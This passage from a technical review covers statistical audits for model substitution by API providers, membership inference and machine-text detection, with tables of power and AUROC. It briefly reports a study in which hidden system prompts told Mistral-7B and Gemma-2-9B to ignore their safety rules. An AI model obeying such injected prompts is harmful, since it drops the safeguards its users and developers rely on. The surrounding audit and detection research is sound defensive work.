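| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
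| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. In each of these audits, only about 20 responses came from the substitute. The limit for short Qwen responses was 7, so around 8 of the 20 had to score above 3. DeepSeek's responses easily met this threshold, but the previous Qwen release's responses were too similar to the current one's. Doubling the number of requests raised the power against that release from 0.33 to 0.62 on short responses and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones.

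Sending more requests did not help detect the same release when the developer's own platform served it. On long responses, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%. Another provider's copy of the same model was easy to detect under those conditions, so the platform's settings probably explain the low power. The platform may have sampled the older model more conservatively, leaving fewer tokens to which the newer model assigns low probability. An audit that reliably detects one deployment of a substitute may therefore miss another.

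The main false positive results exclude ten endpoints that the researchers set aside beforehand because they used 4-bit weights, documented adding their own system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's message) or ignored the requested temperature. Six of the ten exceeded the study's 10% limit for false positives. One Qwen endpoint, which adds a system prompt, had false positive rates of 79% on short responses and 99% on long ones, although the list of honest configurations included a system prompt of the researchers' own. All eight endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short responses, but on long responses the five that served Gemma had false positive rates from 2% to 53%. An auditor can screen for some of these features, but not for a system prompt that the provider keeps secret.

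The researchers also ran adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank test on short responses, with limits based on the same list of configurations. Neither test detected 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release or the smaller Gemma model (power 0.00). The adapted MMD test used only two responses per prompt from each source, but a version closer to the original, with ten, also failed to detect two substitutes for Qwen at rates of up to 25%. When the limit has to allow for many honest configurations, an average difference between two sets of text is weak evidence that a few responses came from another model.

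### Checking every token with a shared seed

DiFR removes most of the randomness that makes the other audits difficult. Sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If a customer can choose the seed, an auditor can reproduce the random numbers and check whether each token is the one the claimed model should have chosen.

The method relies on a common way of sampling. The software takes the model's raw output for each token $i$, called a logit and written $\ell_i$, and adds random noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by the temperature. It then picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as sampling from the softmax. Given a response, the auditor runs the trusted copy over it, recreates the noise from the seed, and computes how far the returned token $t^*$ falls short of the winner:

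$$\delta = \max_i\left(\ell_i + T g_i\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

The score is zero if the service returned the winning token. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large values so that a few rare tokens do not dominate the average.

In the earlier three-token model, the logits equal the log probabilities of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and the temperature is 1. If the noise is 0.2 for a, 1.6 for b and −0.3 for c, the totals are −0.16, −0.01 and −2.60, so b has the highest total. The service scores 0 if it returns b, 0.15 if it returns a, and 2.59 if it returns c. A small numerical difference could explain the 0.15, but 2.59 suggests that something is wrong. Under surprisal, a would score lower than b because a is more probable.

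Small discrepancies are normal even when everyone uses the same weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same request to Qwen3-235B, repeated 1,000 times with sampling turned off, produced 80 different responses. In their own tests, over 98% of tokens still matched when the seed was shared. The auditor can use honest runs to learn how large the remaining differences usually are.

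The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested. The honest runs came from several hardware setups. The third column covers compression of the cache, the memory where the model stores its calculations for earlier tokens.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
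| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

DiFR can detect 4-bit weights from one page of text. It needs thousands of tokens to detect smaller changes, because most tokens are the same either way and provide no evidence. Average surprisal, which doesn't require the seed, needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect changes such as quantization. But it did detect the small temperature change that DiFR's average score missed, because a higher temperature directly makes the text more surprising.

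An honest provider can still trigger a false positive by using different software from the auditor. For this model, running the same weights with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the reference program, produced an average score of 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for the 4-bit copy in vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this reason, and they argue that the user must decide which differences are acceptable. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, DiFR could reliably detect even the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

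A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider sends compressed copies of the numbers inside the model as it processes the text, and the auditor compares them with those from the trusted copy. A match does not show that the claimed model wrote the text, because the provider could generate it another way and then run the claimed model over it. But the provider would still have to pay to run the claimed model, which removes most of the financial motive.

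### An audit without the seed

Most customers cannot rely on a shared seed, because the provider must accept the seed and use a known sampling procedure. DiFR also works without a seed at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that ran Llama 3.1 8B at this setting, with about 500,000 tokens from each.

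Groq's scores fell between those of the reference copy and a copy with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit precision it advertised. Silicon Flow scored close to an 8-bit copy, also as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their difference.

A provider could pass this test by serving the right model only when a customer asks for a temperature of zero. An auditor would also learn little about ordinary use if the provider handles other temperatures with different software. Karvonen and colleagues did not test DiFR with speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a large model by having a smaller one propose several tokens at a time. In that case, an auditor would need to know which proposed tokens the large model accepted.

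### Hidden prompts, hidden reasoning and closed weights

When a service adds a hidden system prompt, the auditor scores the response without part of its context. An instruction to answer in a certain style can then make the response look like it came from a different model, even if the service is running the one it names.

The same sensitivity can help detect hidden prompts. When Zhu and colleagues secretly added prompts that told Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B to ignore their safety rules, the rank test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90. But the test shows only that the responses differ from the trusted copy's, not whether the cause is a harmful prompt, a harmless prompt or a change of model.

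Hidden reasoning causes a more basic problem. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a service may return only the answer. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $h$ for the hidden reasoning, the probability of the answer is:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, h)$$

The auditor cannot sum the answer's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, and scoring the answer straight after the prompt gives a different quantity. An answer that follows naturally from the reasoning may have a very low likelihood without it. None of these papers reports how well likelihood scores work when a service withholds the reasoning.

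The MMD test and the rank test could in principle still work, because the auditor can let the trusted copy reason, discard the reasoning and compare only the answers. The rank test would then require 100 chains of reasoning for every prompt. With DiFR, the auditor could try to regenerate the hidden text from the seed, but a single mismatched token can change everything after it. If each token matched independently 99.9% of the time, the chance of reproducing a 5,000-token chain would be 0.7%.

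If a model's weights are closed, only the company that owns it can use the rank test, *API-TAIL* and DiFR to check its own servers or its partners. Outsiders can still use the MMD test, which computes no likelihoods, if they trust another source of responses. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare the shadow services with the official ones and found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. The outcome depended on the questions. One service's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the test on competition mathematics but failed it on graduate-level science, although LLMmap had identified it as the right model.

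In a check with known models, the MMD test missed 19% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also works from returned text alone, and it estimates how many requests an audit will need. It can also estimate the fraction of requests sent to a substitute model, but only if the auditor has collected responses from that model beforehand. Without such text-based tests, auditors who lack the weights need the provider's cooperation, for example through secure hardware that can attest to the model it is running.

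## Are these four tests one test?

The same ingredients recur in all four audits: the surprisal of a text, the surprisal to expect, and often a second model for comparison. Koike and colleagues proved that for two of the audits, machine-text detection and membership inference, the ideal score is the same ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

$P_M(x)$ is the probability of the text $x$ under the model $M$, and $P_Q(x)$ is its probability in human writing as a whole. At any given false positive rate, no test has more power than one that rejects the null hypothesis when $\Lambda$ passes a cut-off. For membership, however, the proof of this covers only an idealized model.

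### The proof

The detection half follows directly from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Under the null hypothesis, $x$ is a random draw from $P_Q$, and under the alternative it is a random draw from $P_M$. The most powerful score is the ratio of the two probabilities, which is $\Lambda$. This holds for any model, good or bad, but the auditor has to know both distributions, and $P_M$ depends on the prompt and the sampling settings.

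In membership inference, the text $x$ is fixed and the model is random, because it depends on which documents the developer happened to collect. Under the null hypothesis, the developer draws $N$ documents at random from human writing. Under the alternative, the developer draws $N-1$ at random and adds $x$. The most powerful test compares the probability of the resulting model under the two hypotheses, and LiRA starts from the same comparison.

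Nobody can compute a probability distribution over all possible trained models, so Koike and colleagues assume a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. Such a model gives each text a probability equal to its share of the training set, so if $x$ occurs $K$ times among the $N$ training documents, then $P_M(x) = K/N$. Once the auditor knows $K$, the other documents provide no further evidence, because they are random draws from human writing either way.

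Write $q$ for $P_Q(x)$. Without the added copy, $K$ follows a binomial distribution with $N$ draws and probability $q$. With it, $K$ is 1 plus a binomial count from $N-1$ draws. The likelihood ratio for a count of $k$ is therefore:

$$\frac{\Pr(K=k \mid x \text{ added})}{\Pr(K=k \mid x \text{ not added})} = \frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}q^{k-1}(1-q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{N-k}} = \frac{k}{Nq} = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

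In a training set of a million documents, a standard legal notice that accounts for five in every million human documents should occur about five times. If it occurs six times, the ratio of actual to expected occurrences is 1.2, which is almost no evidence that the developer added a copy. An essay with a probability of one in a trillion has an expected count of one in a million, so if it occurs once, the ratio is a million.

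For any single document, $q$ is a constant, so an auditor who could set a separate cut-off for each document would need only $P_M(x)$. Dividing by $P_Q(x)$ matters when the auditor must use one cut-off for many documents, some much more common than others. Membership scores that correct for easy text address the same problem.

### A model with perfect memory

The idealized model gives zero probability to every text outside its training data, so anything it writes is a training document. This is why the two audits reduce to the same ratio. A real language model writes text that was never in its training data. It also gives reasonable probabilities to human documents outside that data, so a high $P_M(x)$ does not imply membership.

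The three-token model from the first section illustrates the difference. It gives the tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every position. Suppose human writers choose them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Text of 100 tokens | z | log Λ (nats) | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.0 | +8.5 | about 5,000 |
| Surprising | +3.7 | −5.5 | about 1/240 |
| Predictable | −3.2 | +21.1 | about 1.4 billion |

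These ratios are the evidence an auditor wants for detecting model-written text. The model is 5,000 times as likely as a person to produce the typical text, but a detector based on z would classify it as human because z contains no information about how people write.

The same ratios are almost no use for testing membership. The three-token model ignores context, so it gives the same probability to every ordering of a text's tokens and cannot have memorized any particular one. Adding the predictable text to a large training set would barely change the model's three probabilities. The correct likelihood ratio for membership is therefore close to 1, not 1.4 billion.

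Real models fall between this one and the idealized one. Koike and colleagues note that developers typically train for one pass over the data, and that other estimates of membership may then do better than $P_M(x)$. Many passes bring a model closer to the theorem's conditions. This fits the results of Hayes and colleagues, whose attack became almost perfect after 13 passes over a small dataset.

### The limit on accuracy

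The theorem also limits how accurate the best test can be. The advantage of a test is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50% when both hypotheses are equally likely. According to the theorem:

$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, P_M)}{8}}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(P_Q \| P_M)$ is the average of $\log(P_Q(x)/P_M(x))$ over human texts. To derive the bound, Koike and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The best possible advantage is half this distance, and by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$.

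This argument is about two distributions over texts, so it covers detection. The two membership hypotheses are distributions over trained models, and the proof does not connect the distance between those to $D_{KL}$. For the idealized model, the missing step can be worked out from the binomial counts. The total variation distance for one document is $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|K/(Nq) - 1|$, where the expectation is over training sets under the null hypothesis. Averaging over documents in proportion to how common they are gives:

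$$\sum_x q_x \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{K_x}{N q_x} - 1\right| = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|\frac{K_x}{N} - q_x\right|\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average distance between $P_M$ and $P_Q$. So for documents sampled at random from human writing, the average advantage is the same in both tasks, and the bound applies to membership on average.

The bound does not cover every individual document. Suppose that human writing consisted of only two texts, one making up 99% of documents and the other 1%, and that a model was trained on 10,000 documents. For a typical training set, the bound would limit a membership test to 50.25% accuracy, but the best test for the rare text is 52.0% accurate, which is eight times as far above the 50% expected by chance.

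The bound is also too loose to be much use for real text. It rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 2 nats, which a 100-token text reaches with an average difference of only 0.02 nats per token. Real models almost certainly differ from human writers by more than that. A large divergence makes detection possible in principle, but it doesn't necessarily make membership easier to detect.

### Fifteen methods on both tasks

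Practical scores need a substitute for $P_Q(x)$. Koike and colleagues divide many of these scores into two groups. The reference score, zlib and Binoculars use an external standard, such as another model or a compression program. The neighborhood score, DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT use alternative versions of the text. If a score works because it approximates $\Lambda$, it should do well at both tasks.

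To test this, they ran seven membership scores, five detectors and four simple baselines on both tasks. These amount to 15 distinct methods, not 16, because the neighborhood score and DetectGPT are the same calculation. The membership test used five sizes of Pythia and five kinds of text from MIMIR, Duan and colleagues' benchmark. The detection test used eight kinds of text from RAID, generated by GPT-2 XL, MPT-30B-Chat and Llama 2 70B Chat. Each text was scored with the model that generated it.

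The methods' rankings on membership inference and on detecting machine-generated text had a Spearman correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the ten best methods for membership inference, the correlation was 0.78. Binoculars, designed as a detector, had the highest average AUROC on both tasks. It also did best on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had to be scored with smaller substitute models. Min-K%, a membership score, did about as well as the strong detectors on that text.

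Methods can rank similarly on both tasks even when their accuracy differs greatly between them. For the largest Pythia model, every method's average AUROC on membership was between 0.53 and 0.58. On detection, Binoculars reached at least 0.995 for abstracts, books, news and poetry from all three generators. An auditor who used Binoculars for both tasks would have a nearly perfect detector of text from these older models, but a membership test only slightly better than guessing. Koike and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns the ideal score and does not imply that accuracy on one task predicts accuracy on the other.

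One exception is the zlib score, which ranked 10th on membership and 14th on detection. It divides a text's loss by its compressed size. This is a reasonable correction for membership, because members and non-members are both human writing and compress about equally well. But machine text has both a lower loss and a smaller compressed size than human text, so the division removes much of the difference used for detection.

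The reference score came last on detection, with an average AUROC of 0.63. The theory suggests it should have done better, because a difference in loss between two models resembles $\log \Lambda$ more closely than any other formula in the test. The uncorrected loss, which is not a ratio, averaged 0.97. The choice of reference is probably the problem. Koike and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model probably also assigns high probability to the larger model's text, so it is a poor substitute for the distribution of human writing.

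There is also some doubt about what the membership ranking measured. *Leak It* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the words in each document, with no access to any audited model, reached an AUROC of 0.646 on a MIMIR split. That is higher than the average for any of the 15 methods. Word-based classifiers and membership attacks both fail on the cleaner Pythia split that Wang and colleagues built.

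The small differences between methods on MIMIR may therefore partly reflect how well each method separates two slightly different collections of human text. If so, the correlation would show that the same scores are sensitive to differences in wording in both tasks, and would be weaker evidence about traces of training. A better test would repeat the comparison on documents such as Banaei and colleagues' matched pairs, where the documents used for training were chosen at random.

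### The same score with the sign reversed

The theorem does not cover model-identity tests, but one of them uses a detection score almost unchanged. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the expected log probability $\mu$ from the actual one and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If one model fills both roles at a temperature of 1, then $\log p(x) = -\sum_t s_t$ and $\mu = -\sum_t H_t$, so:

$$d(x) = \frac{-\sum_t s_t + \sum_t H_t}{\sigma} = -\frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}} = -z$$

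*API-TAIL* points out this equality, which is exact apart from small minimum values that software sets for the variances.

The sign changes because the model has a different role in each test. In detection, the alternative hypothesis is that the model wrote the text, so its probability belongs in the numerator of the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$. In an identity test, the null hypothesis is that the claimed model $M$ wrote the text, so its probability belongs in the denominator. For a single response and a known substitute $M'$, the ideal ratio would be $P_{M'}(x)/P_M(x)$. This is not the inverse of $\Lambda$, because a substitute model does not write like the human population. The two ideal tests are therefore only analogous, even though the two computed scores are equal by algebra.

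If the substitute used the human probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the example, the ideal ratios would be inverted, and the surprising text would be about 240 times as probable under the substitute as under the claimed model. Now suppose the substitute is more predictable than the claimed model, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Then the predictable text is about 450 times as probable under the substitute. *API-TAIL* would not count this response, because it treats only high z as suspicious. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute has to guess whether to look for high or low z.

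The equality also holds only at a temperature of 1, and *API-TAIL* normally fits the temperature to each batch. When the researchers fixed it at 1, power against their main substitutes at a 10% substitution rate fell from 0.33, 0.69 and 1.00 to zero in three of four settings. The limit on outliers had to allow for every temperature an honest provider might use, which left it too high to detect the substitute. Fixing the temperature made no clear difference in the fourth setting, short responses from Gemma.

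### From one item to a benchmark

Contamination tests such as LLM Dataset Inference compare the average membership score of the suspect items with that of the comparison items. If auditors had a true likelihood ratio $\Lambda_i$ for each item, and the items were independent, they could do better by adding up the logarithms of the ratios. The document discussed earlier had an average loss of 2.98 nats with training and 3.00 without, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each member like this adds 0.125 nats of evidence on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. A hundred such members add 12.5 nats on average, equivalent to a ratio of roughly 270,000.

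That calculation assumes that the developer trained on all the items or none. If the developer trained on a random tenth of them, the correct ratio for each item is a mixture:

$$0.9 + 0.1\,\Lambda_i$$

A hundred items now provide an average of only 0.14 nats, a ratio of 1.15. Matching the evidence from the fully contaminated set would take nearly 9,000 items.

An identity audit has the same mathematical structure when a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, but the evidence is spread differently. Counting outliers works well in that audit because a single response from another model can be extremely improbable under the claimed one. One pass of training on a benchmark usually changes the likelihood of each item only slightly, so an average is more useful than a count.

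Existing contamination tests that average scores over items share this structure, but the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to them. They use substitutes for $\Lambda_i$, such as Min-K%, and the fraction of the items that the developer used is usually unknown. The scores also all come from one model, so they are not fully independent. Other contamination tests are even further from the theorem's setting. CoDeC counts the items on which an added example lowers the model's confidence, and ConStat does not use likelihoods.

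### A score learned from examples

Instead of choosing a formula in advance, Sun and Cai let labeled examples decide how to combine token probabilities. Their method, likelihood-array regression (LAR), from August 2026, scores each token many times, with the context starting at a different point each time:

$$\ell(s,t) = \log p(x_t \mid x_s, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A 100-token text gives 4,950 of these values. For each value, LAR also computes the gain over the token's log probability with no context, standardized versions of both quantities, and how quickly the standardized log probability changes as the context grows.

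LAR-1 is a logistic regression that sums a contribution from each position in this array. LAR-2 adds second-order features, which combine pairs of values for the same token. These can capture, for example, whether a word that is improbable after a short context becomes probable after a long one. Sun and Cai fit a separate regression for each task, so the two tasks use the same measurements to compute different scores.

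The table shows the range of AUROCs across five scoring models for each task, with the best text-only classifier for comparison.

| | Membership inference | Machine-text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,650 Wikipedia passages from WikiMIA | 600 human passages and 600 from GPT-4o |
| LAR-1 | 0.914 to 0.960 | 0.985 to 0.996 |
| LAR-2 | 0.953 to 0.983 | 0.987 to 0.995 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.970 | 0.980 |

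The membership results are less impressive than they look, because WikiMIA's members and non-members come from different years and differ in vocabulary. The text-only figure of 0.970 comes from *Leak It*, which followed Das and colleagues in training a classifier on word counts alone. That classifier identified 90% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while LAR-2 identified 75% to 93%, depending on the audited model. The two papers split the data differently, so small differences between their results mean little, but LAR's results are not evidence that it detects whether a model was trained on a text.

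LAR could be using the same signal as the word counts. A token's probability with little or no context mostly reflects how common the word is. In a test with the smallest Pythia model, adding the no-context comparison raised LAR-2's AUROC on WikiMIA from 0.830 to 0.906, the largest gain from any group of features.

A text-only classifier can legitimately do well at detection, because authorship affects the text. Membership is a fact about the training run, so in a fair membership test the same kind of classifier should do no better than chance. Sun and Cai also matched their detection data fairly well. They had GPT-4o continue the first 120 tokens of each human passage, cut both versions to the same length, and kept each pair together when splitting the data.

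Even so, the text-only detector StatDetectLLM reached 0.980 on these passages, and an older one, RADAR, reached 0.839. Both were trained on other datasets, whereas LAR was trained on passages from this one. When Sun and Cai trained a simpler regression on the same labels and 12 summaries of the ordinary token probabilities, it reached only 0.79 to 0.88, so labels alone do not explain LAR's results. Much of the benefit came from shorter contexts. With one scoring model, LAR-1 had an AUROC of 0.937 using only the full context and 0.988 using the whole array. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a token's probability given only the previous token can be more informative than its probability given the full context.

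The second-order features helped only with the membership task, where they raised the AUROC by 0.023 to 0.039 for every audited model. They changed the detection AUROC by no more than 0.005 in either direction. This may be because a memorized passage contains words that the model predicts poorly from the last few tokens but well once it has enough context to identify the passage. Detecting that difference requires measuring the same token at two context lengths, whereas machine authorship may be detectable at each length on its own.

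Results on WikiMIA cannot confirm this explanation. More context may not help an older model predict words tied to the news in an article about a 2023 event, but it does help with an article about an event covered in its training data. The second-order features would capture that difference even if the model had been trained on neither article. Detection with LAR-1 was also so close to perfect that there was little left to improve. Wang and colleagues' shuffled Pythia data would provide a fairer test, because the text alone does not reveal whether it was used in training. If the second-order features still helped there, the gain would have to come from the model's training on the text.

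## Which reference model should do the scoring?

An ideal test compares probabilities that auditors can't compute, so they have to estimate at least one of them with a reference model. The reference model can stand in for an unknown generator, human writing in general, the audited model as it would have been if it hadn't been trained on the disputed document, or the claimed model itself. A model that works well in one of these roles can be useless in another.

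### Four roles

Suppose a detector simply uses the log-likelihood of a text under a reference $R$. Write $M$ for the distribution of the generator's texts and $Q$ for the distribution of human ones. On average, machine texts score higher than human texts by:

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\log R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log R] = H(Q) - H(M) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, R) - D_{KL}(M \,\|\, R)$$

The auditor can't change the entropies $H(Q)$ and $H(M)$, which measure how unpredictable each source is under its own probabilities. The choice of reference affects only the two divergences, so the gap is widest when the reference is close to the generator and far from human writing.

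A detector can also subtract the log-likelihood under a second reference that represents human writing. Unlike the first reference, this one should be close to human writing and far from the generator, because its score is subtracted. In the earlier three-token example, the typical text has a log ratio of 8.5 nats when the denominator uses the human probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the denominator uses a close relative of the generator, with probabilities of 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the log ratio falls to 0.1 nats. This is probably why Koike and colleagues' reference score, which used such a relative, failed at detection.

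For membership inference, split the audited model's log-likelihood into a baseline $b(x)$, the value without training on the document, and a gain $g(x)$ from that training. Do the same for the reference. The difference between the two models is then:

$$\log p_M(x) - \log p_R(x) = \left[b_M(x) - b_R(x)\right] + \left[g_M(x) - g_R(x)\right]$$

The auditor wants to isolate $g_M(x)$. The reference model must therefore have the same baseline as the audited model, which requires similar training, and it must not have trained on the document, so that $g_R(x)$ is zero.

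An identity test needs the claimed model's exact weights, because it is supposed to reject even close relatives of that model. Suppose an honest service runs the three-token model, but the auditor scores its responses with a closely related model whose probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. At a fixed temperature, a typical 100-token response from the service has a z of about 4.2, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that a different model produced it.

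| Reference stands in for | Used in | Should be close to | Training data that spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown generator | Machine-text detection | The generator, and not human writing | The human texts under test, which then look machine-written |
| Human writing in general | Machine-text detection | Human writing, and not the generator | Machine-written text |
| The audited model without the document | Membership inference | The audited model in every other respect | The disputed document |
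| The claimed model | Model-identity test | Nothing short of the same weights | None, because it is a copy |

### Small models as detectors

In practice, a detector's reference model has to stand in for many generators at once. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) used 23 models to detect text from 15 generators. The models scored 300 human and 300 machine texts at a time with DetectGPT's method, which compares a text with slightly rewritten versions of it.

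Scoring with a model close to the generator helped a little. OPT-6.7B, an open model from Facebook, detected its own text with an AUROC of 0.91. Smaller models from the same family reached 0.87 to 0.89 on that text, and the smallest GPT-Neo model reached 0.86. But on text from ChatGPT, the small OPT-125M reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.58 for OPT-6.7B and 0.45 for GPT-J-6B. Partly trained models did better still. Among the Pythia checkpoints that Mireshghallah and colleagues compared, the final one was consistently the worst detector.

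They attribute this to large models fitting human writing better. The better fit lowers $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, R)$ in the formula above, which narrows the gap between human and machine text. If the generator's text is also about as varied as human writing, the gap can close or reverse.

But a small model isn't always the best reference. The experiment covers only models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and generators from 2023 or earlier, and *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) cites a method called Glimpse that improved detection by using stronger scoring models. The formula also describes only raw log-likelihood, while scores such as Fast-DetectGPT subtract an expected value that also changes with the reference.

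Tang and colleagues compared five reference models on 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from GEN. Their score, CPD, had an AUROC of 0.94 with Falcon-7B and 0.92 with the smaller, older GPT-Neo-2.7B, but only 0.87 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Plain log-likelihood did best with Llama-3.1-8B, but its AUROC was only 0.54.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made a larger difference. Replacing Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version lowered CPD's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.80. The tuned model scored human texts more like machine texts, raising their average from 0.06 to 1.49, while the average for machine texts barely moved, from 4.57 to 4.62.

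The best reference also depends on how the detector uses it. Jiang and colleagues ran several detectors with three model families. The table gives power at a 5% false positive rate, first on EvoBench and then on RAID.

| Detector | Falcon-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 29% / 8% | 37% / 8% | 49% / 8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 51% / 38% | 56% / 62% | 30% / 25% |
| Binoculars | 52% / 68% | 57% / 70% | 33% / 37% |
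| SPADE | 78% / 67% | 90% / 80% | 93% / 84% |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worst with Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three, while SPADE, which learns from labeled examples, did best with it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training Qwen3 to reason and follow instructions changes the likelihood patterns that the untrained detectors rely on. The choice of reference model also affects whether Binoculars beats a trained classifier. On RAID, RoBERTa scores 49%, while Binoculars scores 37% with Qwen3-8B and 70% with the Llama pair.

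### A newer pair and almost no recall

The largest drop comes from *NormDetect*, an October 2026 study of web posts. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) wanted to see how much machine text a platform could catch if it allowed almost no false accusations. They used RAID, which has eight sections, including news, recipes and Reddit posts. Its machine text includes unedited passages and passages altered in eleven ways, such as paraphrasing and misspelling.

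For each detector, they set the cut-off so that it flagged 0.1% of 3,000 human documents. They measured recall on 600 machine texts, most of them altered, and false positives on another 7,521 human documents. They then replaced the standard Falcon-7B pair with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-4-12B and set the cut-offs again.

| Detector | Recall with Falcon-7B pair | Recall with Gemma-4-12B pair |
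|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars on cleaned text | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 14.3% |

Binoculars caught 248 of the 600 texts with the old Falcon pair and 4 with the new Gemma pair. Cleaning, which removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters, made little difference with the Gemma pair. The alterations don't explain the drop, because it also occurred on unedited machine text. Binoculars had a recall of 75.5% on that text with the Falcon pair, but with the Gemma pair, none of the three existing detectors that Cui and colleagues compared on this subset flagged any of it.

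The very strict cut-off explains only part of the result. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about three of the 3,000 human documents determine where the cut-off falls, so a few unusual ones can greatly reduce a detector's recall. But even at 1%, Cui and colleagues found that Binoculars on cleaned text and Fast-DetectGPT caught fewer than 10% of machine texts.

The paper doesn't explain the drop. The age of the test data may be one reason. RAID's eleven generators, which range from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 2, were released between 2019 and 2023. Falcon-7B is from the end of that period, while Gemma 4 came out in 2026 and may be a poor substitute for such old generators. The result doesn't show how the Gemma pair would do on text from 2026 models, where the Falcon pair has its own problems. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B is also newer than every RAID generator and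 gave Binoculars its best results in Jiang and colleagues' test. Size doesn't explain the drop, because Binoculars on cleaned text recovered to 7.7% with the larger Gemma-4-31B pair, the opposite of what the 2023 finding about small models would suggest.

NormDetect, the detector that the paper proposes, offers a clue about what went wrong. It combines the Binoculars score on cleaned text, $b(x)$, with the output $h(x)$ of a small classifier for each section:

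$$s(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\frac{b(x)-\mu_b}{\sigma_b} + \kappa\,\frac{h(x)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ put the two scores on the same scale. The classifier uses eight numbers, most of them from the same two models, including averages and spreads of surprisal and the Binoculars score. An automatic rule sets the weight $\kappa$ using training data, subject to a limit on false positives. The rule set it to 0.4 for the Falcon pair and 1.0 for both Gemma pairs. A weight of 1.0 removes the separate Binoculars term, so the Binoculars score is used only as one of the classifier's inputs. NormDetect still detected more than ten times as many cleaned texts as Binoculars did, so the Gemma models' probabilities contained some evidence of machine authorship that the Binoculars score alone did not capture.

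### Detectors that depend less on the reference

Tang and colleagues list several recent detectors that compare an instruction-tuned model with the base model it came from. The tuned model stands in for machine writing and the base model for human writing, which roughly matches the two roles in the ideal ratio. A base model trained on web pages full of chatbot output would represent human writing less well.

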